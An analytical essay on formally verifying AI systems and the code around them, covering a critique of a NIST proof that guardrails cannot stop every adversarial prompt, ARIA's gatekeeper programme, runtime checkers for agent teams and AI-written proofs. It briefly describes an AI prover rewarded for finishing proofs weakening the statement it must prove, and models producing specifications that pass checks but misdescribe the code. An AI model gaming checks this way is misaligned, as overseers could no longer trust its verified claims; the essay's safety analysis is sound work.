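Rice's theorem does not apply to a single transformer with a limit on the length of its input and reply. Every run ends and the number of inputs is finite, so running them all would decide any property of its outputs. Gross and colleagues did this with their 16.8 million lists, but with 100,000 possible tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, which is too many to run. An agent that can write and run programs of any length has no such limit, and Rice's theorem rules out a complete checker for all agents of that kind.

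The first premise also excludes some properties that matter for safety. Two programs may compute the same function even if one takes a second and the other a year, so "halts within 60 seconds" is not a property of the function. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, likewise finds that Rice's theorem cannot settle in general whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable. Fox was answering a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and others that had used the theorem this way.

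### The NIST result

On 9 June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a mathematical proof about guardrails, the filters and rules that stop an AI system from answering harmful requests. The proof's author, Apostol Vassilev, says in NIST's announcement that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The paper is Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Slightly tidied, the argument runs:

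1. A policy blocks a certain set of prompts. The set is infinite, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
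4. Now write a program that searches all blocked prompts and all proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some x, and then outputs that x. It consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to store. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, which contradicts the statement it had just proved. So for large n, a sound checker cannot prove the statement for any x, although it is true of infinitely many.

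The argument up to this point is Chaitin's theorem, which is correct, but it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a guardrail only has to decide whether to let the prompt through. The argument also defines its prompts as ones that the policy already blocks. For example, all five steps apply to a guardrail that accepts a hundred approved questions and blocks everything else, yet no attack outside the list gets through.

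Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The theorem is that there is a true statement the checker cannot prove. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about x is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because no checker can prove the statement, but being unable to prove a false statement is not a limit on what a checker can do.

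The practical claim may well be true of guardrails that interpret ordinary language, but the evidence for it is empirical. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, an academic discussion or instructions. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails continually and plan to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, with the aim of making attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This is sensible advice for anyone who runs a chatbot, whether or not a theorem supports it.

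Some finite rules can still withstand every prompt. The rule against unapproved payments can, because the program that enforces it never has to interpret a prompt.

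## Checking what a model produces instead of the model

The program that enforces the payment rule checks each payment rather than the language model that proposed it. The same arrangement can work for plans, programs and control actions. As in proof-carrying code, the supplier, here an AI system, provides a proof that its proposal meets a specification, and a small checker accepts the proposal only if the proof is valid.

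Checking a model's outputs leaves the model itself unproved, so nobody has to reason about its weights or about every prompt it might receive. A sound checker rejects a false proof regardless of how the model produced it. But someone has to specify which outputs are acceptable, and if an output acts on the physical world, the specification must also describe that world.

### World model, specification and verifier

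The best-known version of this architecture comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification says which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a sound numerical bound, showing that the system or its output meets the specification if the world model is right.

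Write π for the rule by which the system chooses its actions, m for the world model and ψ(π, m) for the probability that π leads to a forbidden state in the world that m describes. The proof obligation is then

ψ(π, m) ≤ p,

where p is the largest acceptable risk. To check a single plan, take π to be "follow this plan".

The world model can also leave some probabilities unspecified. For a pedestrian, it might list everything the person could do next without assigning a probability to each option, and the bound must then hold for every option. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

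With a world model, a specification can cover what happens after the system acts, which a property of the network alone cannot do (the embedding gap). But the world model also becomes part of the trusted base. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics is at level 4. On their scale for specifications, a rule in ordinary language that a second AI system interprets is at level 2, and a handwritten formula for a limited property, like the payment rule, is at level 3. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

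The prospects for their eight examples are uneven. One example is translating a program from C to Rust. The specification requires both versions to do the same thing and the Rust version to lack certain kinds of security flaw, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is a medical agent whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, with a model of the human body as its world model. The translation specification is close to a proof obligation, while the medical one is still only a stated goal that no verifier could begin to check.

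### A delivery plan for a hospital

Suppose an AI system plans deliveries of a drug to a hospital that has 16 doses left (all the numbers are invented). The forbidden state is one in which a patient needs a dose and none remain, and the specification allows at most a 0.1% chance of that before the next delivery. In the world model, the hospital uses 2 doses on an ordinary day and 5 on a bad day, and each day independently has a one-in-ten chance of being bad.

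The system proposes that the next delivery should arrive after five days. Five ordinary days use 10 doses and each bad day adds 3, so 16 doses cover two bad days but not three. The chance of three or more is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00856.

Under this plan, the probability that the hospital runs out is 0.86%, so the checker rejects it. The system then proposes having 3 extra doses delivered today. With 19 doses, the hospital runs out only if at least four of the five days are bad, which has a probability of 0.046%, and the checker accepts. The check is the same whether the plan came from a language model, a conventional optimiser or a pharmacist.

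Now suppose that outbreaks cause the bad days, so they come in clusters. One day in ten is still bad overall, but after a bad day the chance of another is one half. The probability of at least four bad days in five rises to 2.1%, about 45 times what the checker calculated and 21 times the limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the days are independent, and in this hospital they are not.

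A more cautious world model would assume nothing about how the days depend on each other. The chance of at least four bad days could then be as high as 12.5%, and the hospital would have to stock 25 doses, enough for five bad days in a row, to meet the limit. That is 6 more doses than under the stronger assumption. For many drugs the extra doses are cheap, but if the drug is expensive or spoils quickly, the hospital might reasonably prefer to study its outbreaks.

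Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for an unreliable world model. If a plan is certain to be safe according to the model, and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and hourly steps, the guarantee drops to 49% after thirty days. It also holds only if ε covers every cause of model error, including those nobody thought of.

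When a system acts continuously, checking each action separately may not be enough. A crane trolley moving at 3 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 4.5 metres to stop. A checker that tested only whether the next tenth of a second was safe would approve full speed two metres from a forbidden area, when the trolley could no longer stop in time. The obligation for each action must therefore be that the trolley can still stop in time afterwards. If the AI system's next proposal fails the check, a simple backup controller applies the brakes.

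### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build this architecture is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In early 2024 its first director, David Dalrymple, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI*, calling the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. Another AI system would train a controller and search for a proof about it, and a formally verified checker would check the proof. The controller could be a neural network trained to be easy to verify. There would be no proof about the much larger models that helped produce it.

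The thesis contrasts this with testing, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions. The gatekeeper's obligation covers every starting condition C in a possibly infinite family:

for every C, P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p.

Dalrymple also gives a sample definition of harm. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that somebody is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI system had done nothing. The comparison keeps the system from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway, but it needs a sensible baseline. If an electricity grid would collapse without active control, a controller that let it collapse would satisfy the formula, because doing nothing would have harmed the same people. A grid controller should probably be compared with the present operators instead.

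The first plan had three strands: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. For the machine-learning strand, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation, after up to five teams had spent three and a half months writing full proposals. For the applications strand, nine teams began work on possible uses. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes their task as developing quantitative safety guarantees.

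In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would soon have many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected.

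Version 2 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann published in May 2026 as the new director, adds a second reason for changing course. The original plan was made in the hope of an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Ammann now thinks a timely consensus on this is less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA has also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications. That phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but such services had meanwhile made high-risk capabilities openly available.

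The applications strand now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and containing AI agents. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay about the call for proposals, the teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their goals. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

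ARIA's stated reasons don't include world models proving too difficult, but the programme has moved to the area where they are easiest to write, because programming languages and processors, unlike hospitals, can be defined exactly. In Version 2, ARIA keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later goals. It also expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. It funds tools that help people audit those specifications and assumptions, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model.

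The physical pilots have produced few results so far. The one that ARIA features, led by a start-up called HASH, is about pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses, which it is now working with companies to build and test. This is useful groundwork, especially for the specifications, but ARIA reports no figures comparing the performance of checked and unchecked plans. The programme ends in 2027.

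### The dispute about physical guarantees

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made a much stronger claim in 2023. They called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. Both later joined Dalrymple and colleagues, whose paper summarises the proposal. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Finding a proof is hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people can safely use a design from an AI system they don't trust.
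2. The laws of physics are known well enough to prove things about physical machines as well as programs.
3. Engineers can prove simple devices correct, such as sensors, memory and processors, and combine those proofs into proofs about larger systems.
4. AI will soon make the proofs cheap.

The suggested products include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

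Andrew Dickson accepted much of what formal methods do for software but objected to extending them to the physical world. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove what will happen. Omohundro replied that physics does have such rules for everyday purposes, because the Standard Model and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary experience. They do so at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Engineers in each discipline also have formal models of their subject, and some scientists have begun to write theirs in Lean.

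Omohundro may well be right about the laws, but a proof also has to get from them to a statement about a pump or a liver. The discussion that followed used the freezing of water as a test case. One side held that a big enough computer could derive the freezing point from the Standard Model. The other answered that scientists never work that way. They choose approximations that suit the problem and rely on measurements to know which ones will do. Even the nucleus of an oxygen atom, with its 16 protons and neutrons, was far too complex to simulate directly from the theory of quarks. Both sides can be right, and Dickson's conclusion would still hold. The models that engineers can actually compute with rest partly on measurement, so a proof that uses them will miss whatever the measurements missed.

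Dickson's second objection is that even with perfect laws, predicting what a substance does to a person requires initial data about that person's body that nobody can measure in enough detail. The usual answer is to prove the property for every state the measurements allow. This works if the property holds across a wide range of states, which is more likely when people design systems to be verifiable, as Omohundro advises. The hospital's checker, for example, requires the number of doses but no data about the patients. But measurements of a human body would leave so many possible states that a new molecule would almost certainly do harm in some of them, and the proof would fail.

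Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to people who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a planner needs a model that is right about the one plan it carries out, whereas a safety proof needs a model that is right about everything that could go wrong. Their stronger answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where others can dispute them.

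Dickson pointed out that engineers have never had guarantees of this kind for complex physical systems, and that formal methods are not widely used even for software. Omohundro accepted this as some evidence of difficulty but expected circumstances to change, since stronger attackers would make proofs more necessary and AI would make them easier to produce. Omohundro also passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, which has come true. That supports the fourth premise but does little for the second, because a better prover doesn't make a model of the liver more accurate.

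The closest precedent is HACMS, a US defence research programme that Ammann cites. Its verified software components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can protect the software in a physical machine, but the proofs don't cover how the helicopter flies.

A supporter of proof-carrying code raised what may be the hardest problem for the whole approach. Proving that a program does what its author wants is feasible, but proving that it harms nothing else would require describing everything else it might affect. That includes other people's software, with faults nobody has found yet, and living things, which would be even harder to describe.

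Asked whether the aim was to prove that an AI system like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting software, cryptography, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI. Untrusted systems would supply designs with proofs, and trusted systems would check them. This aim is much easier to justify, and ARIA's new programme is close to it, but it protects only the systems that people rebuild in this way. ARIA (2026) makes a similarly modest case for its cybersecurity call, arguing that fewer weaknesses in software would let defenders concentrate on those that remain.

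### Checking while the system runs

A single check on one plan doesn't cover a team of AI agents that may change shared files, budgets and permissions thousands of times a day. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes running a proof checker alongside each component. Each component has a condition that its state must always satisfy, and it votes on each proposed change. A coordinator commits a joint change only if every component agrees and a condition on their combined state holds. The coordinator can itself be a component of a larger team.

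The main theorem, which has been checked in Lean, is that if every component and every coordinator meets its local obligations, the whole hierarchy meets the top-level specification. This applies Turing's idea about column totals, that checking the parts can establish the whole, to a system that keeps changing. The agents are treated as opaque proposers, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how they reason.

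An example in the paper shows how narrow the guarantee can be. Two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor approves only totals up to 5. The first agent spends 2, and the supervisor signs this off and lets the second agent act alone. The second agent then spends 6. The total of 8 is within the budget, so the coordinator commits it without asking the supervisor, whose last signature was for 2. Every step passed its check, even though the supervisor would have refused to sign off a total of 8.

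Gopinath is unusually explicit about what else a checked step leaves open:

- It doesn't show that the specification is the right one. Choosing acceptable limits remains a job for people and institutions.
- It doesn't show that the assumptions are true. A sensor may confirm one at the moment of checking, and it may fail before the action is finished. If the assumptions contradict each other, they prove anything at all.
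- It doesn't show that every real effect passes through the checker. The theorem is about a mathematical gate, and someone has to prove separately that the deployed software corresponds to it.
- It doesn't show that anything useful will happen. Gopinath includes a checked example that satisfies the safety conditions and can never take a joint step.

To deal with the last point, the paper asks for two specifications, one for the behaviours that the system must be capable of and one for those that it may produce:

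required ⊆ possible ⊆ permitted.

The second inclusion is the usual safety obligation. The first rules out a system that refuses everything, but it requires only that useful behaviour be possible. Showing that the useful behaviour will occur, and by when, requires a further proof.

The distributed checker doesn't exist yet. Gopinath plans next to build a prototype with one parent and two child copies of Lean, then measure the checking overhead. That overhead matters because a checker that takes too long can cause harm. Gopinath warns against assuming that stopping or waiting for approval is always safe. At the hospital, for example, the 16 doses run out even if the checker rejects every delivery plan.

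## What AI-written proofs have done to the cost of verification

A checker that accepts only proved programs or plans is of little use if nobody can afford the proofs, and until recently hardly anyone could. The usual example is the seL4 kernel, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). This works out to 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about two lines of verified C per working day. If a person-year costs $200,000 (an invented figure), verifying the kernel cost about $4 million, or $460 a line. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

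For that price, seL4's developers got a strong result: the C code does exactly what its specification describes, for every input. Proving was only part of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that experts spent years on the specification before a single proof mattered. (Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise.)

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would transform the economics of verification. Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because a small checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. The first gains were modest. Lean reports that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same piece of data in conflicting ways.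 The 39,000 lines took 27 working days, four or five times faster than the estimated five or six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

Later in 2026, teams of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. They produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. At $25 per million tokens (also an invented figure), that is $150,000, less than the cost of the person-year above.

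### Fuzz tests as specifications

Much of the evidence on ordinary software comes from Anthropic's project with Theorem, a verification start-up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project avoided most of the work of specification by using fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library that reads XML files, for instance, a developer writes a short program that passes any string of bytes to the library and then exits. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, runs tests like this for many open-source projects. Each test already specifies which function to call and which outcomes count as failures, so Anthropic and Theorem only had to change "for the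 inputs we tried" to "for all inputs":

for every input s shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally on s.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 fuzz tests run without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on every possible input. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could replace the proofs. The whole project took a few weeks.

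OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The total is 900 times the number of lines in seL4's proof. If each line took as many tokens as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proofs would have taken about 83 billion output tokens. At $25 per million, that comes to $2 million, or just under $9,000 per fuzz test. This is a very rough guess, because proofs about machine code are probably more repetitive than number theory, and it leaves out the cost of the text the agents read.

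Some of the statements were false at first because the code had bugs. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library. For those libraries, the theorem applies only to the repaired code, so it gives no assurance to a company that still runs the old version.

The theorem also applies only to a kind of machine that few customers own. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a fixed memory budget, a single thread and a program that contains its own copy of every library it uses. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual Linux C library, when the program starts. The proofs cover programs built with musl, a simpler alternative. Even string comparison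 is much simpler in musl, where it compiles to 14 instructions with 4 jumps on RISC-V. The glibc routine that Leip's team worked on has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

Leip's team, from the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, began work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and published a first proof six weeks later. It covers every run of one small program from start to finish. The proof still assumes a single thread and one specific processor, and it does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins. One small program is far less than 123 libraries, but the proof suggests that the RISC-V restriction could be lifted with more work.

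Omissions from the statement being proved are harder to fix. An XML library that silently dropped every second element would pass a fuzz test unless the test happened to contain an assertion that caught the fault. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Because the rules are implicit, a prover has no statement to prove.

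Anthropic and Theorem went further where they had a fuller specification. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. Python's official interpreter is an ordinary program, so the researchers tested that description by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

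### Signal's machine code

Encryption needs a more demanding specification than "does not crash". A statement about secrecy has to define an attacker, including what they can intercept, alter and compute. In June 2026, Lean still described an effort to verify the messaging service Signal as a "moonshot". On 10 November, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

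DeepMind's Signal verification took four weeks, according to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). DeepMind estimates that expert teams would previously have needed years. Human experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs in Lean, and Signal's staff commented on the method. Kohli and Chaudhuri count over three million lines of proof, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The EconoTimes article also reports that the proofs cover only a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages that DeepMind built around Signal's library, not the whole library. The theorem therefore doesn't cover group chats or the app on a user's phone.

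DeepMind also tested whether its specification was strong enough. In a separate copy of the code, the team restored two bugs that Signal had fixed long before, and for each one the agents produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. The test is like trying a braking specification on a car with a taped-over camera, and it's good evidence that the specification isn't trivial. It can't show that the specification excludes kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

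Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code. If that means 1% of the lines of proof, they had to review 30,000 to 65,000 lines, several times the length of the seL4 kernel. At 200 lines an hour (an invented figure, and optimistic for cryptography), one reviewer would need four to eight working weeks, at least as long as the agents took to write everything.

### Reading the specification

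The effort needed to write proofs has fallen much faster than the effort needed to decide what to prove. Suppose specification took a quarter of seL4's 20 person-years (a hypothetical share). Even if the proofs took no effort, those five person-years would remain, and better provers would not reduce them.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same shift at a company that makes software for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The team let Claude write proofs largely on its own, because an incorrect proof fails the check. Writing the trusted base took more effort than the proofs. To review it, the team put each theorem in English beside its version in Lean. The exercise exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics: one protocol had a slightly weaker secrecy property than the company had claimed.

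Tolmach and Klaus give reasons for caution about letting a model write the specification too. In one example, a researcher gave a model the deliberately false step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51." The right answer is 45. The model translated this into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. About a third of the statements Lean accepted therefore had errors it could not detect. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove.

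The most impressive results come from cases where someone else had already written the statement to be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long, and Anthropic's team used a program to confirm that Claude's version matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The fuzz tests and the compression standard also existed before the project began. Theorem's *lf-lean* uses an existing program as the specification. Its tool takes definitions and theorems written in Rocq and automatically generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. Models then translated and proved 97% of 1,276 statements, and the hardest took people about two days. Signal is the main exception because experts had to choose the properties, and its specification needed the most careful review.

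*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) draws a more radical conclusion from the same developments. (Keles counts a billion lines in the Anthropic project, not 180 million.) When a tester reports a bug, anyone can rerun the input and see the failure. A proof needs no human review, but its trusted base does, and a mistake in that base can invalidate a claim about every possible input. Proving properties of compiled code helps because it removes the compiler from the trusted base and replaces many programming languages with one machine model. The models of the processor and of Linux remain in the trusted base.

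Keles argues that when researchers called seL4 or CompCert "formally verified", outsiders could assume the properties were worth proving, because nobody would spend 20 person-years on a trivial theorem and other experts reviewed these systems and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand. At that volume, few projects get such scrutiny, and a worthless theorem takes almost no effort to prove. Keles therefore wants to replace the phrase "formally verified software" with "verifying X properties of Y", accompanied by a list of what is proved and what is trusted.

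This seems right, and the practice is easy to adopt. In 2025, Succinct announced a collaboration to verify all the core components of one of its products. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong properties of certain parts. With Keles's wording, customers would have known this from the start. The title of Keles's essay is too strong, though, because people can read a short specification and can test a long one with known bugs, as DeepMind did.

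### Code around a model

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote the compact proofs about small transformers, are also among the people behind the Anthropic and Theorem project, whose proofs are about compiled programs, not weights. For AI companies, the closest equivalent is the ordinary software around a model, and much of it has a purpose that someone can write down.

A permission system decides which actions an agent may take, and the payment rule is a typical obligation for it. A sandbox confines the programs that an agent runs. Its obligation might be that no program inside it can change a file outside one folder or open a network connection, whatever the program does. An inference engine calculates the model's output. If w stands for the weights and f_w for the function that they define, its obligation is:

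for every input x, run(w, x) = f_w(x).

The inference engine is a good candidate for Theorem's approach because engineers often start with a slow, simple version and then rewrite it for speed. The slow version can serve as the specification. Requiring identical outputs is too strict because the two versions round differently. Someone has to choose a tolerance, but even a tiny difference in one score can change the next token and then the rest of the reply.

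The October proofs would not cover such an engine as they stand. Inference engines normally use many threads and graphics processors, neither of which is in Anthropic and Theorem's machine model. The 64 MB limit also allows only 32 million parameters at two bytes per weight, far fewer than a large language model has. A permission system is much easier to verify, because its inputs are short messages and it can run on a single thread.

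Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, applied these tools to code around a model by asking Claude to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes fixing bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on which of two events happens first). This is an excellent result for finding bugs, but Claude took a common shortcut by writing the formal model from the code. Any theorem is therefore about Claude's interpretation of the code, and the proof would still succeed if Claude had overlooked an error path.

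In a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus describe, Claude was asked to specify how a real database implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. It returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with the database. Across leading models, specifications scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model with a fixed, tested program instead of a language model, or at least running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Proofs about compiled code avoid this translation, although people still have to trust the model of the processor.

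A proof about any of these programs doesn't improve the model's replies, because even a correct inference engine will calculate a harmful reply if the weights define one.

### Why cheap proofs help less with weights

Better provers don't supply the missing formal specification for "helps with a weapon". Even when a property can be specified, they have less to work with in a trained network than in ordinary code. Claude can often reconstruct the intermediate assertions for an XML parser from its code because a programmer had a reason for each line, but training leaves no such reasons for a network's weights. An AI prover might find a short argument for why the noise in Gross and colleagues' transformers cancels, but such an argument may not exist.

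Neural networks are also harder to repair than ordinary software. When Claude failed to prove that a library never crashes, it could often change a few lines and try again, leaving the rest of the library the same. A counterexample for a network rarely shows which weight to change. Developers can retrain the network, but this may alter its answers to any other input, so they have to prove all the other properties again.

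AI provers could still reduce the cost of the proofs around a network. Claude and AlphaProof Code write the kind of proof that Daggitt and colleagues needed for the car in the cross-wind. AI provers might also reduce how much of the verification tools' code has to be trusted without proof. The unproved Python in Murray's certifier is less than a quarter of seL4's length and has a clear specification: never certify an image that isn't robust. Desmartin and colleagues judged it nearly infeasible to prove a mature network verifier correct, but they based that judgment on what proofs cost before AI provers.

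Finding a proof about the network itself still requires a specialised verifier. AI has made these verifiers cheaper to build, as Vibecheck showed, but that does not reduce the number of ReLU combinations they have to handle.

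## What would make an obligation commercially checkable

The best tools at VNN-COMP 2026 needed at most six hours of computing to settle every ACAS Xu query, which costs $18 at $3 an hour (an assumed price). But a cheap proof search is not yet a product. For a company to buy, run and rely on a check as a routine service, six conditions have to hold:

1. Buyers, sellers and regulators agree on the statement, including the numbers in it.
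2. A largely automatic tool can check it, so that each new system doesn't need its own verification expert.
3. The seller can quote the cost in advance.
4. A third party can check the result.
5. Rechecking after an update is cheap.
6. Someone pays, because of the law, liability or sales.

A seller can offer a known cost even if the verifier doesn't always finish, by setting a time limit, charging for the attempt and reporting how many queries are still undecided. Agreeing on the statement to be proved is harder, and the statements that are easiest to agree on may not be the ones customers want proved. Local robustness is easy to agree on because it doesn't depend on what the network is for, which is probably also why few customers would pay for a proof of it.

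### Four checks that became routine

In 1994, Intel's customers learned that its Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The chip looks up part of each division in a table, and *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to 16 missing entries, five of which could cause wrong results. Intel considered this "an extremely minor technical problem", but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), who work at Intel, say the company's focus on verifying arithmetic began with that bug.

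Arithmetic suits proof because everyone agrees on the right answers and tests cover almost none of the cases, since two 80-bit numbers can form 2¹⁶⁰ pairs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes a project that went beyond arithmetic. The team used proofs as the main check on the whole part of the chip that carries out its 2,700 kinds of basic instruction, and dropped the usual coverage tests for it. They reran a selection of the proofs on the changing design every night and all of them every week.

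The work took about 20 person-years. A new processor design typically occupies more than 500 engineers for two to three years, so the proofs took at most 2% of the labour. At $200,000 per person-year, the rate assumed earlier for seL4, they cost $4 million, less than a hundredth of the cost of replacing the Pentiums. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any major part of the design. One was missed because the specification left a case undefined, and another because nobody had yet done the proof. The third was an error in a protocol, which the circuit followed correctly.

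Kaivola and colleagues deliberately gave the human verifier a large role in Intel's proofs, including writing the invariants, so the proofs were not automatic. Intel could do this because it had its own experts and didn't have to convince an outside buyer. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Kama, 2021) describes such verification as standard practice in virtually all Core projects over two decades.

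Hardware makers write most Windows drivers, the programs through which the operating system controls devices, and a faulty driver can crash the whole computer. Microsoft therefore needed a checker that people outside the company could run. Its Static Driver Verifier checked drivers against shared rules, such as "acquire and release this lock in strict alternation". *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* explains that the same rules apply to thousands of drivers, which spreads the effort of writing them. The developer only had to supply the script that builds the driver.

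In one run, the tool checked 100 drivers against 80 rules. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, or 13.5 seconds each on average. The tool abandoned any check that ran longer than 20 minutes, and more than 97% of the checks produced a pass or a bug. During the development of Windows 7, the tool found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers after Microsoft had already applied all its other tools.

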